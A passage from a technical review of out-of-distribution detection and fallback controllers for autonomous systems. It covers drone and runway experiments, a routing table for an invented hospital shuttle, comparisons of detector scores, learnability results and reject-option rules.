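Two simulations used a simplified drone with a monitor that never made a mistake, so they tested only the planning. In the first, the drone was landing by camera, and its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. The fallback-safe controller abandoned the landing and climbed away, while a controller that assumed vision would always work crashed.

In the second, the drone had to cross a strip 2 metres wide, representing a busy road, where landing was forbidden. It could land safely on either side. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone before the strip and crossed only after finding a fallback plan that ended on the far side. Another controller flew normally, looked for a landing place only after vision had failed, and came down on the strip. Both controllers had a fallback and a perfect monitor, so the difference came from whether the drone had kept a safe landing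 place within reach.

The third simulation tested the monitor as well. An aircraft taxied down a runway in a realistic flight simulator while a neural network estimated its heading and its distance from the centre line. The network's 40,000 training images were all taken on clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

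Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. An estimate counted as a fault if it was wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The rate of missed faults stayed within the calculated bound at every risk level. With the total risk set at 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft that had no fault. With the risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the stopped aircraft would have left it without the stop.

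These results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The weather in the test and calibration runs came from the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Each run can also contribute only its first fault, so 100 runs can't guarantee a risk below about 1%, and a 1% risk would be far too high for a real airport.

### Choosing among several fallbacks in time

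Later work has used language models to choose or create the fallback. These models can apply general knowledge to a scene, such as the danger of landing on a burning roof, but they are slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced AESOP, which separates detection from the choice of response. A detector compares the current scene with earlier safe ones 20 times a second. When it flags a scene, a large language model reads a description of the scene and either lets the robot continue or picks one of several recovery regions.

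The planner keeps every recovery region reachable for K time steps, the longest the answer is assumed to take, so the robot can wait without losing an option. But if the language model wrongly classifies a hazard as harmless, the robot returns to its original task. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a simple field test can give an upper bound on typical network delay. A connection may sometimes be slower than usual, so a cautious designer would add a default response for when K steps pass without an answer.

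*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does the slow work before any input is flagged. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places, which took 5.82 seconds on average on a real drone. Another model lists hazards to avoid, such as people or high temperatures, which took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds depending on the model. After a flag, the drone only has to check places against the list and plan a path. The check took 0.011 seconds and the path 1.28 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds. With only two seconds to respond, the drone would usually, but not always, have a plan in time.

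The hazard check can also be wrong. On scenes that a walking robot recorded in a room under construction, the check's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, ranged from 66% to 90% depending on which model compared the descriptions. Ganai and colleagues also acknowledge that the system treats dangerous areas as fixed circles, so it doesn't allow for moving obstacles or wind.

### When to return control to the model

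Sinha and colleagues' 2023 controller never returns to the vision model after a fault, because its statistical guarantee covers only the first fault. This may be acceptable for a rare emergency, but a shuttle that stayed out of service after every patch of glare would be little use.

If control returned as soon as one input went unflagged, a score close to the threshold could switch control back and forth many times a minute, which engineers call chattering. The simplest remedy is to wait until conditions have been good for some time before returning control. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) adds the condition that the risk has been acceptable for T seconds and proves that its guarantee still holds. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum time before the next switch.

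Another remedy is to require a margin. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control only if another switch is unlikely for at least m steps. One of its conditions is h ≥ mη|ḣ|, where h is the distance from the boundary of the recoverable set, ḣ is its rate of change and η is the length of a step. If h is 6 and changes by 2 per second, the margin lasts 3 seconds.

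The same paper treats this return rule as a matter of convenience because the switch to the safety controller still protects the system. That argument is weaker when the switch depends on an OOD detector, because the detector misses some inputs and every return to the model is another chance for a miss. A low score alone is therefore weak evidence for returning control, and confirmation from another sensor or a person would strengthen it.

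Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan can't continue. For example, a shuttle that has pulled over needs a new plan before it moves off.

### A routing table for the shuttle

A routing table lists the response to each kind of flag. The table below is for the invented hospital shuttle, which can now fall back on a crawl controller or a remote operator as well as stopping. The crawl controller uses no machine learning. It drives at 4 km/h and brakes for anything the laser scanner measures within 3 metres of the shuttle's path. The remote operator answers within 30 seconds.

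The designers assume that a person could be 8 metres ahead when a flag appears. The shuttle needs 4.3 metres to stop, which leaves 3.7 metres, or 0.9 seconds at full speed, before it must start braking. They also place a warning line 20 metres before the campus exit, which leaves 3.8 seconds before braking must start.

| Flag | Time available | Response | Condition for returning to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
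| The shuttle crosses the warning line before the campus exit | 3.8 seconds | Stop, then let the operator steer it back | The shuttle is behind the line and the operator approves |
| Visibility falls below 100 metres | Minutes, because fog usually thickens slowly | Crawl to the next stop and wait there | Visibility stays above 120 metres for 10 minutes |
| The image is too bright or has too little contrast | 0.9 seconds | Crawl | 50 normal images in a row, which takes 5 seconds |
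| The laser scanner measures an unknown outline | 0.9 seconds | Stop and ask the operator | The operator has identified the object and the scanner shows a clear road |
| A person vanishes from the model's list | 0.9 seconds | Assume for three images that the person is still there, then stop | The operator confirms where the person went |
| Any other flag, or no signal from a detector | 0.9 seconds | Stop | The operator has found and cleared the cause |

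When several flags appear together, the most restrictive response applies. The three images in the fifth row take 0.3 seconds, which leaves enough time to brake. If the person reappears on the list during those images, the shuttle continues. The crawl controller in the second row relies on the laser scanner, so the designers must test separately whether the scanner still works in fog.

If the designers forget the row for bright images, the last row applies, so the shuttle stops in low sun and waits for the operator to clear it. This is safe, but on clear evenings it could happen on every trip, and the shuttle would soon use up the four needless stops a month that its specification allows for low sun.

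If the last row is missing too, the result depends on what the software does with a flag that matches no row. If it only notifies the operator, the shuttle may travel 125 metres at full speed in the 30 seconds before the operator answers, while its vision model overlooks people in the glare. A loose cable that disconnects the detector would be just as dangerous, because the detector would raise no flags and, without a row for a missing signal, the software would treat every image as familiar.

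Leaving a cell in the last column empty also causes problems. On a tree-lined road, sunlight may hit the camera through one gap after another. If the shuttle didn't wait for 50 normal images before speeding up, it would speed up in each patch of shade and brake again in the next patch of sun.

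## Choosing a detection method

An out-of-distribution detector flags an input based on a score, and detection methods differ mainly in what that score measures. A typical classifier passes an input x through a series of layers. The next-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, h(x). The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the probabilities, the logits, the features or the input itself.

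### Scores from the model's outputs

If z_k is the logit for class k, softmax gives that class the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced, is the largest of these probabilities. The detector flags inputs for which it is low. The energy score uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so here the detector flags high values.

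Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy can rank the same inputs differently. In a model with three classes, the logits (5, 1, 1) and (9, 5, 5) give the same top probability, about 0.965, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are about −5.04 and −9.04, and lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so the second input looks more familiar by energy. A third input, with logits (9, 6, 6), has a top probability of about 0.909 and an energy of about −9.09, which makes it the least familiar of the three by MSP but the most familiar by energy.

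MSP and the energy score E(x) are related by log(MSP) = z_max + E(x), where z_max is the largest logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses this relation to explain why MSP loses information. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher z_max and a lower E(x), so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

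A low energy may reflect the class more than the image, because some classes get large logits on familiar data even when the evidence in a particular image is no stronger. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

Other detectors in this family use the largest logit alone or the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. All of them add little computation because the classifier has already computed what they need. MSP and entropy also work with a purchased model that returns only probabilities.

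### Scores from the model's features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary and how they vary together. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation raises the score more in a feature that varies little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 16 for the second.

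Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data, so it uses no averages. The value of k is often small, such as 5.

Box abstraction, the method used in Outside-the-Box, records the smallest and largest value of each feature during training and flags an input if any feature falls outside that range.

To see how these methods differ, suppose a network has two features, and the training images of one class form two equal clusters, near (0, 0) and (10, 10). Two new inputs are at (5, 5) and (0, 10), both far from any training image.

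- A single box around the class runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, so it accepts both inputs.
- The Mahalanobis score of (5, 5) is zero, because that point is the class average, so the detector accepts it as perfectly familiar. It flags (0, 10), which lies across the direction in which the features vary.
- The nearest training images are about 7 units from (5, 5) and 10 units from (0, 10), so a nearest-neighbour detector can flag both.

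The nearest-neighbour detector has to store the training features and search them for every input. A box detector needs only two numbers per feature, the minimum and maximum, but a single unusual training image can enlarge the box.

### Scores that need no classifier

Some detectors measure a simple property of the input. For brightness, one possible score is |b(x) − m| / d, where b(x) is the image's average pixel value, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that average across the training images. If m is 120 and d is 20, a washed-out image with an average of 220 scores 5. Engineers can check such a rule by hand, and simple properties did better than the model's features in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues. But the rule misses new content that hardly changes the average brightness, such as a porter pushing a bed.

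A density model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs and flags inputs where this density is low. Li and colleagues object that a detector also needs the density of OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

In one example, the inputs are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A bad model, centred far to the left of all the data, scores larger numbers as more unusual and has an AUROC of 0.92.

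The density also depends on details that may not matter to the designer. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are familiar.

The same conflict appeared in experiments. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to a network's features for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. They also tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It detected photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having seen any in training.

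### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also give the model examples of what to reject. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier to label familiar inputs correctly and to be as unsure as possible about a collection of outliers. The quantity they minimise is

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. In a variant, developers train the model to assign low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to outliers.

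The detector then depends heavily on the chosen outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of the energy variant is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those outliers. Nothing guarantees how this classifier will treat inputs that resemble neither. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with photographs as outliers, it got better at detecting most kinds of new content but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images as well as on the objects with a changed appearance mentioned earlier.

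Adding a class for "anything else" has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that neither label uncertainty nor distance from the training features is the probability that an input came from a different source. They tested both kinds of score in their experiments.

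Output scores can be poor detectors because a model can have low confidence on familiar inputs and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes, so more than one label would be right. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, the output scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. For unfamiliar images of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance.

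Detectors that score a network's outputs often miss OOD inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD collections, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. MSP missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and energy, largest logit and entropy each missed more than 60%. They also tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs, but every output score missed at least 95% of the pairs taken from image captions.

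For feature scores, they separated two causes of error. The first is that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images sometimes overlap, as with the cats and dogs described earlier. To estimate how often, they trained a simple linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, which no real detector could do, and it still misclassified some images. They call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might have removed part of it. The second cause is that irrelevant features can obscure the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required OOD images, and the directions that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on the others.

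Li and colleagues also tried several common remedies besides sample outliers:

- **Combining scores.** Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other collections.
- **Measuring disagreement.** Ensembles and Bayesian methods compare several plausible versions of a model. With more training data the versions come to agree, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one experiment, detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.
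- **Using a larger model.** The largest network they tested, which had trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on images of new classes.

The last result is less discouraging with a larger network. MSP missed 83% of those images with a small network and 56% with the largest network, where using the largest logit instead reduced the share missed to 45%. Some of this improvement may come from benchmark contamination, since a training collection as large as that network's can include the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes to anyone who wants to use a classifier for detection, but they don't think it solves the problem.

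### When only errors matter

The argument is weaker if the designer wants to catch errors from any cause. A model may well mislabel a photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp, so a flag could be useful even though the photograph is familiar. Label uncertainty is the right thing to measure for this purpose.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel separately tested how well MSP distinguishes a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, only 5% of the answers were wrong and the AUPR with errors as the positive class was 43%, so a designer would still have to accept many false alarms. The wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%.

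The argument applies fully to new classes, because every missed OOD input is also a missed error. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

When new classes are rare, most errors are on images from familiar classes, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) may catch them. But if an error on a new class could kill someone, the designer also needs a detector that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

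### What familiar data cannot teach

Li and colleagues want new methods for estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. There are theoretical limits on how well any method can do this without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that is trained only on familiar data and then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every allowed distribution as the training data grow.

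Training only on familiar inputs can't guarantee a detector close to the best possible one unless the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are restricted, because the two may overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all fall below 0.5 or all fall above it. In either case, the best detector flags the half of the range that contains them and is wrong 25% of the time. But the training data would come from the same distribution in both cases, so the learner can't know which half to flag, however much data it has. A detector that flags the wrong half is wrong 75% of the time, and no rule can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both cases.

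Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves such impossibility results for AUROC as well as for error rates, and identifies conditions under which detection is learnable. For a standard type of neural network and inputs that don't overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but only because the number of possible images, though astronomically large, is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single detection algorithm to work everywhere.

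*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and then shows ways around it. If we assume only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separate, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below a(1 − a), where a is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When that share is 10%, the limit is 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that never flags anything. The limit exists because a gap between two training examples could contain either familiar or unfamiliar inputs, and a finite sample isn't enough to determine which. The paper also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection becomes learnable when the learner is restricted to a sufficiently simple class of detectors that contains a perfect one.

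The positive results depend on what the designer can assume. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of some training example will never miss an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This method is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 and threshold τ. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly, within a known limit.

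Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two strengths of learnability. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, a designer can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough. They call this uniform learnability. Without that limit, the learner still succeeds eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every distribution.

Even when the number of examples needed can be calculated, it can be very large. Covering a line of length 1 with segments of length 0.1 takes 10 examples, but covering a ten-dimensional cube the same way takes 10 billion, and network features often have hundreds of dimensions. Real features may occupy a much smaller region, which would reduce the number needed. The assumed gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and it did not exist for the network that gave cats and dogs nearly the same features.

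### Why rankings change

If every detector relies on assumptions, its ranking should depend on the network and the kind of unfamiliar input. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four collections of small images. They sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far by their similarity to the training images. They looked for groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best, rather than a single winner.

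| Task | Convolutional network trained from scratch | Pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Probability scores such as MSP | Probability scores such as MSP |
| Near OOD | Energy and largest logit | No single family |
| Middle and far OOD | Mostly scores based on distances and angles between features | Mostly scores that measure what remains after projecting features onto their main directions |

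The pattern partly followed the geometry of the features. Scores based on class averages and boundaries did better in networks with neural collapse, where the features of each class gather tightly around their average and line up with the weights of the last layer.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of this geometry to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without using any OOD data for that network. They trained the predictor on one convolutional design and tested it on another. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, using the best detector on the shortlist cut the gap to the best of all 22 by 55% for near OOD data, 75% for middle and 80% for far.

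Those figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because they assume that the designer picks the best detector from a shortlist of about eight. Random shortlists of the same size also beat the fixed choice. Compared with those, the predicted shortlists shrank the gap by 36%, 36% and 65%. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, so a designer who uses a transformer still has to test candidates on the actual model.

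Small changes in processing can matter as much as the choice of detector family. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 6% of the ImageNet comparisons, while a version that first scales every feature vector to the same length was the best in 34%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a study in which Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks. The networks shared one design and differed only in their training, yet no detector was the best for all of them.

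### Predicting missed people

A designer can train a second model to predict the first model's errors, instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs and hoping that those are the ones the first model gets wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained such a model for YOLOv8, which finds objects in images. They labelled each training image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person and "safe" otherwise.

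Their predictor, KGFP, compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes mainly from YOLOv8's features and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Small networks convert both into vectors of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Training pushes the score up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. Random vectors with this many entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so an input unlike anything either network was trained on should get a low score and be flagged.

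On everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted. It found only 65.1% to 65.5% in the images that nearest-neighbour distance and two other OOD detectors accepted. These detectors helped little because YOLOv8 can miss a person in an ordinary photograph that contains nothing unfamiliar.

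The comparison isn't quite fair, since KGFP learned from labelled failures and the OOD detectors did not. Most of the gain seems to come from the labels and from combining two sources. A version with a conventional classifier head instead of the angle reached 83.7%, while a classifier trained on the same labels but given only DINO's description reached 69.1%.

The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. YOLOv8 alone found 29.1% of the people in these images on average, compared with 34.2% in images accepted by KGFP and 32.8% in those accepted by nearest-neighbour distance. In bad weather, the case closest to driving, the figure was 66.1% for YOLOv8 alone and 71.4% in images accepted by KGFP. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its results.

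For the hospital shuttle, such a predictor could help with ordinary pedestrians the vision model misses. The shuttle would still need the non-camera signal that the specification calls for, because both networks use the same image and glare can hide a person from both. Running the second network also takes time, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Matching methods to targets

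No single family of methods covers all three targets, so a specification that includes them all usually needs more than one detector. The shuttle could use brightness and contrast to detect low sun, and nearest-neighbour distance to detect unknown laser-scanner outlines.

| Family | Targets it can serve | What it needs | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outside the model scope, mainly errors on familiar inputs | The model's probabilities | Misses new classes that the model labels confidently; flags familiar inputs with several valid labels |
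| Energy | Outside the training distribution, especially near OOD on convolutional networks | The model's logits | Also misses confidently labelled new classes; mixes differences between classes with evidence about the input |
| Mahalanobis distance | Outside the training distribution | Features and labelled training data | Irrelevant features hide useful ones; a class with several clumps has a misleading average |
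| Nearest-neighbour distance | Outside the training distribution | Features, stored training data and time to search them | Can't separate inputs with overlapping features; catches few errors on familiar inputs |
| Box abstraction | Outside the model scope, if built from inputs that the model handled correctly | The range of each feature in training | Accepts empty areas inside the box; extreme examples stretch it |
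| Simple input properties | Outside the ODD; changed appearance outside the training distribution | The raw input or another sensor | Can't recognise new content |
| Density models | Outside the training distribution | Training inputs and a separate model | A better fit can detect worse; results depend on details that may not matter |
| Training with sample outliers | Outside the training distribution, if the samples resemble what will occur | Outlier data and permission to retrain the model | Unreliable on other kinds of outliers; can lower the model's accuracy |
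| Failure predictor | Outside the model scope | Labelled failures; for KGFP, also features and a second vision model | Much smaller gains on unfamiliar kinds of images; must be retrained when the model changes |

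## Setting the threshold and the rejection rule

A detection method only produces scores. The designer must decide which scores lead to rejection, meaning that the system sends the input to a fallback instead of using the monitored model's answer. One approach is to assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and work out which rule has the lowest total penalty. Another is to limit how often each kind of mistake may happen and look for a rule that stays within those limits.

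### Chow's rule

Chow's rule of 1970 rejects an input when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of rejecting. Suppose the model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y | x), and ℓ(y, a) is the cost of answering a when y is correct. The expected cost of answering a is then

r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(y, a)

The system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost and rejects the input if even that answer costs more than a rejection.

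For example, suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives an image a 5% probability of melanoma and a 95% probability of a harmless mole. The clinic assigns a loss of 100 to overlooking a melanoma, 20 to a needless operation and 2 to a referral to a dermatologist. The expected loss is 5 for answering "mole" and 19 for answering "melanoma". Both are higher than the 2 for a referral, so the system refers the patient even though the model is 95% confident. If the probability of melanoma were 1%, "mole" would have an expected loss of only 1, and the system would give that answer.

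When every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of c, the rule simplifies to rejecting inputs whose top probability is below 1 − c. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) gives this form. With c = 0.1, the system accepts a prediction only if the model is at least 90% confident.

Chow's rule works for ambiguous inputs but is unreliable for inputs in regions with little or no training data, a case *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls novelty rejection. The rule can fail there even if the classifier learned its training distribution perfectly.

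Suppose an expert judges a photograph 90% likely to show a rash, 9% a mole and 1% a melanoma. The classifier has no class for rashes, so it divides 100% between moles and melanomas. Its probability for a mole is 0.09 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.90, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 accepts this answer even though it has a 91% chance of being wrong.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed confidence threshold solves this problem in general. If the only aim is to detect one new class, the best rule compares the model's top probability with the probability the same class would get if the new class were included, and rejects the input when the ratio of the first to the second is too high. In the rash photograph, that ratio is ten.

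### Adding unfamiliarity to the rule

Narasimhan and colleagues start from a loss that covers three kinds of mistake:

L = (1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(accepted and misclassified) + c_in × P_in(rejected) + c_out × P_out(accepted)

P_in is a probability over in-distribution inputs and P_out over OOD inputs. The designer chooses two weights, c_in for rejecting an in-distribution input and c_out for accepting an OOD one. The remaining weight goes to ordinary errors. The best rule comes from comparing acceptance with rejection for a single input x. Here p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and p_max is the top class probability.

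1. Rejecting x contributes c_in p_in(x) to the loss.
2. Accepting x contributes (1 − c_in − c_out) p_in(x)(1 − p_max) + c_out p_out(x), provided the model answers with its top class.
3. Rejection is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first. Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule: reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p_max) + c_out p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

If p_in(x) is zero, rejecting x costs nothing, so the system should always reject it.

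With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, ordinary errors get a weight of 0.6. The table applies the rule to three inputs and compares it with two special cases. Setting c_out to 0 gives Chow's rule, which rejects an input when 1 − p_max exceeds c_in / (1 − c_in), or 0.111. Setting c_out to 0.9 gives ordinary errors no weight, so the rule rejects an input when the density ratio exceeds 0.111.

| Input | Top probability | Density ratio | Combined score | Combined rule | Chow's rule | Density ratio alone |
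|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.18 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.075 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.255 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The combined rule rejects A and accepts B, although the model is more confident about A. No confidence threshold could do that, because any threshold high enough to reject A would also reject B.

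The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises as inputs become less familiar. At these costs, it accepts an input with a density ratio of 0 only if the top probability is at least 0.83. At a ratio of 0.2 the threshold is 0.93, and above a ratio of one third the rule rejects every input, regardless of confidence.

### How the costs depend on the share of OOD inputs

A and B show how the rule works, but their costs would be unusual in practice. c_out has to reflect how often OOD inputs occur as well as how much harm they do. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, separate the two. Their rule rejects an input when

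r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π / (1 − π) × g(x) > ε₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the model's answer if the input is familiar, g(x) is the density ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), and π is the share of OOD inputs. The losses are ε₁ for rejecting a familiar input, ε₂ for accepting an OOD input, and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD input, since using a fallback incurs some loss even when it is needed.

Dividing the rule in the earlier example by 0.6 puts it in this form, as r(x) + 0.5 g(x) > 0.167. If accepting an OOD input adds a loss of 1 compared with rejecting it, the same as the loss from an ordinary error, the factor 0.5 implies that a third of all inputs are OOD. If only 1% are, the factor falls to about 0.01 and input A scores 0.055, so the system should accept it. To justify the original factor at a 1% share, the added loss from accepting an OOD input would have to be about 50 times the loss from an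 ordinary error. That may be realistic for the hospital shuttle, but the designers should state it explicitly.

### Estimating the density ratio

The rule needs the density ratio, and nobody knows the density of inputs that haven't occurred yet. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two substitutes.

An existing OOD score computed from familiar data alone can replace the density ratio, but if it approximates the ratio poorly, the otherwise optimal formula can do worse than confidence alone. In tests on CIFAR-100 photographs with house numbers as the OOD images, confidence alone had an average risk of 0.318, and adding a score for the part of the features outside their main directions reduced it to 0.204. With close-up textures as the OOD images, adding the same score raised the risk from 0.350 to 0.461. A score based on the size of the feature vector helped with both collections, but on an ImageNet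 network it did worse than confidence alone on all eight OOD collections.

The other substitute learns the ratio from inputs recorded in use, which are an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. Engineers train a classifier to distinguish this mixture from the training data, which gives an estimate of p_mix(x) / p_in(x). If a share m of the mixture is familiar, then

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = (p_mix(x) / p_in(x) − m) / (1 − m)

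Suppose 90% of the recorded inputs are familiar, and we estimate that an input is 0.95 times as common in the recordings as in the training data. Its density ratio is then (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.5. If the estimate were 1.00 instead, the ratio would be 1.0. This calculation multiplies errors in the estimate by 10, or by 100 if 99% of the recordings are familiar, so the method is least precise when OOD inputs are rare.

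In the experiments, this approach usually had the lowest risk when the recordings and the test contained the same kind of OOD images, but the methods that used only familiar data often did better when the kinds differed.

Recorded inputs are still worth collecting, because the limits on learning a detector from familiar data alone also apply to the combined rule. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves this, and it too uses recorded inputs to estimate the ratio.

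A designer who cares only about errors may not need to distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead bases its score on the ratio between the distribution of inputs the model gets right and the distribution of those it gets wrong. This covers every kind of shift without distinguishing between them, but estimating the ratio requires examples of both correct and incorrect predictions.

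### Limiting rates instead of assigning costs

Costs are hard to set when they have different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two ways to avoid this problem for familiar inputs. A designer can limit the error rate among accepted inputs and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs to accept and minimize the error rate. Both lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's, but the threshold is found differently.

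The 2023 paper by Franc, Prusa and Paplham extends this idea to OOD inputs. In one version, the designer sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs to accept. The other version replaces the second limit with a minimum purity, which is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. Both versions minimise the error rate among the accepted familiar inputs and lead to a score of the form r(x) + μ g(x). The designer finds μ and the threshold by trying combinations on test data.

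Purity depends on how common OOD inputs are. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of OOD inputs has a purity of 93.4% when a quarter of all inputs are OOD and 99.8% when 1% are.

| What the designer fixes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|
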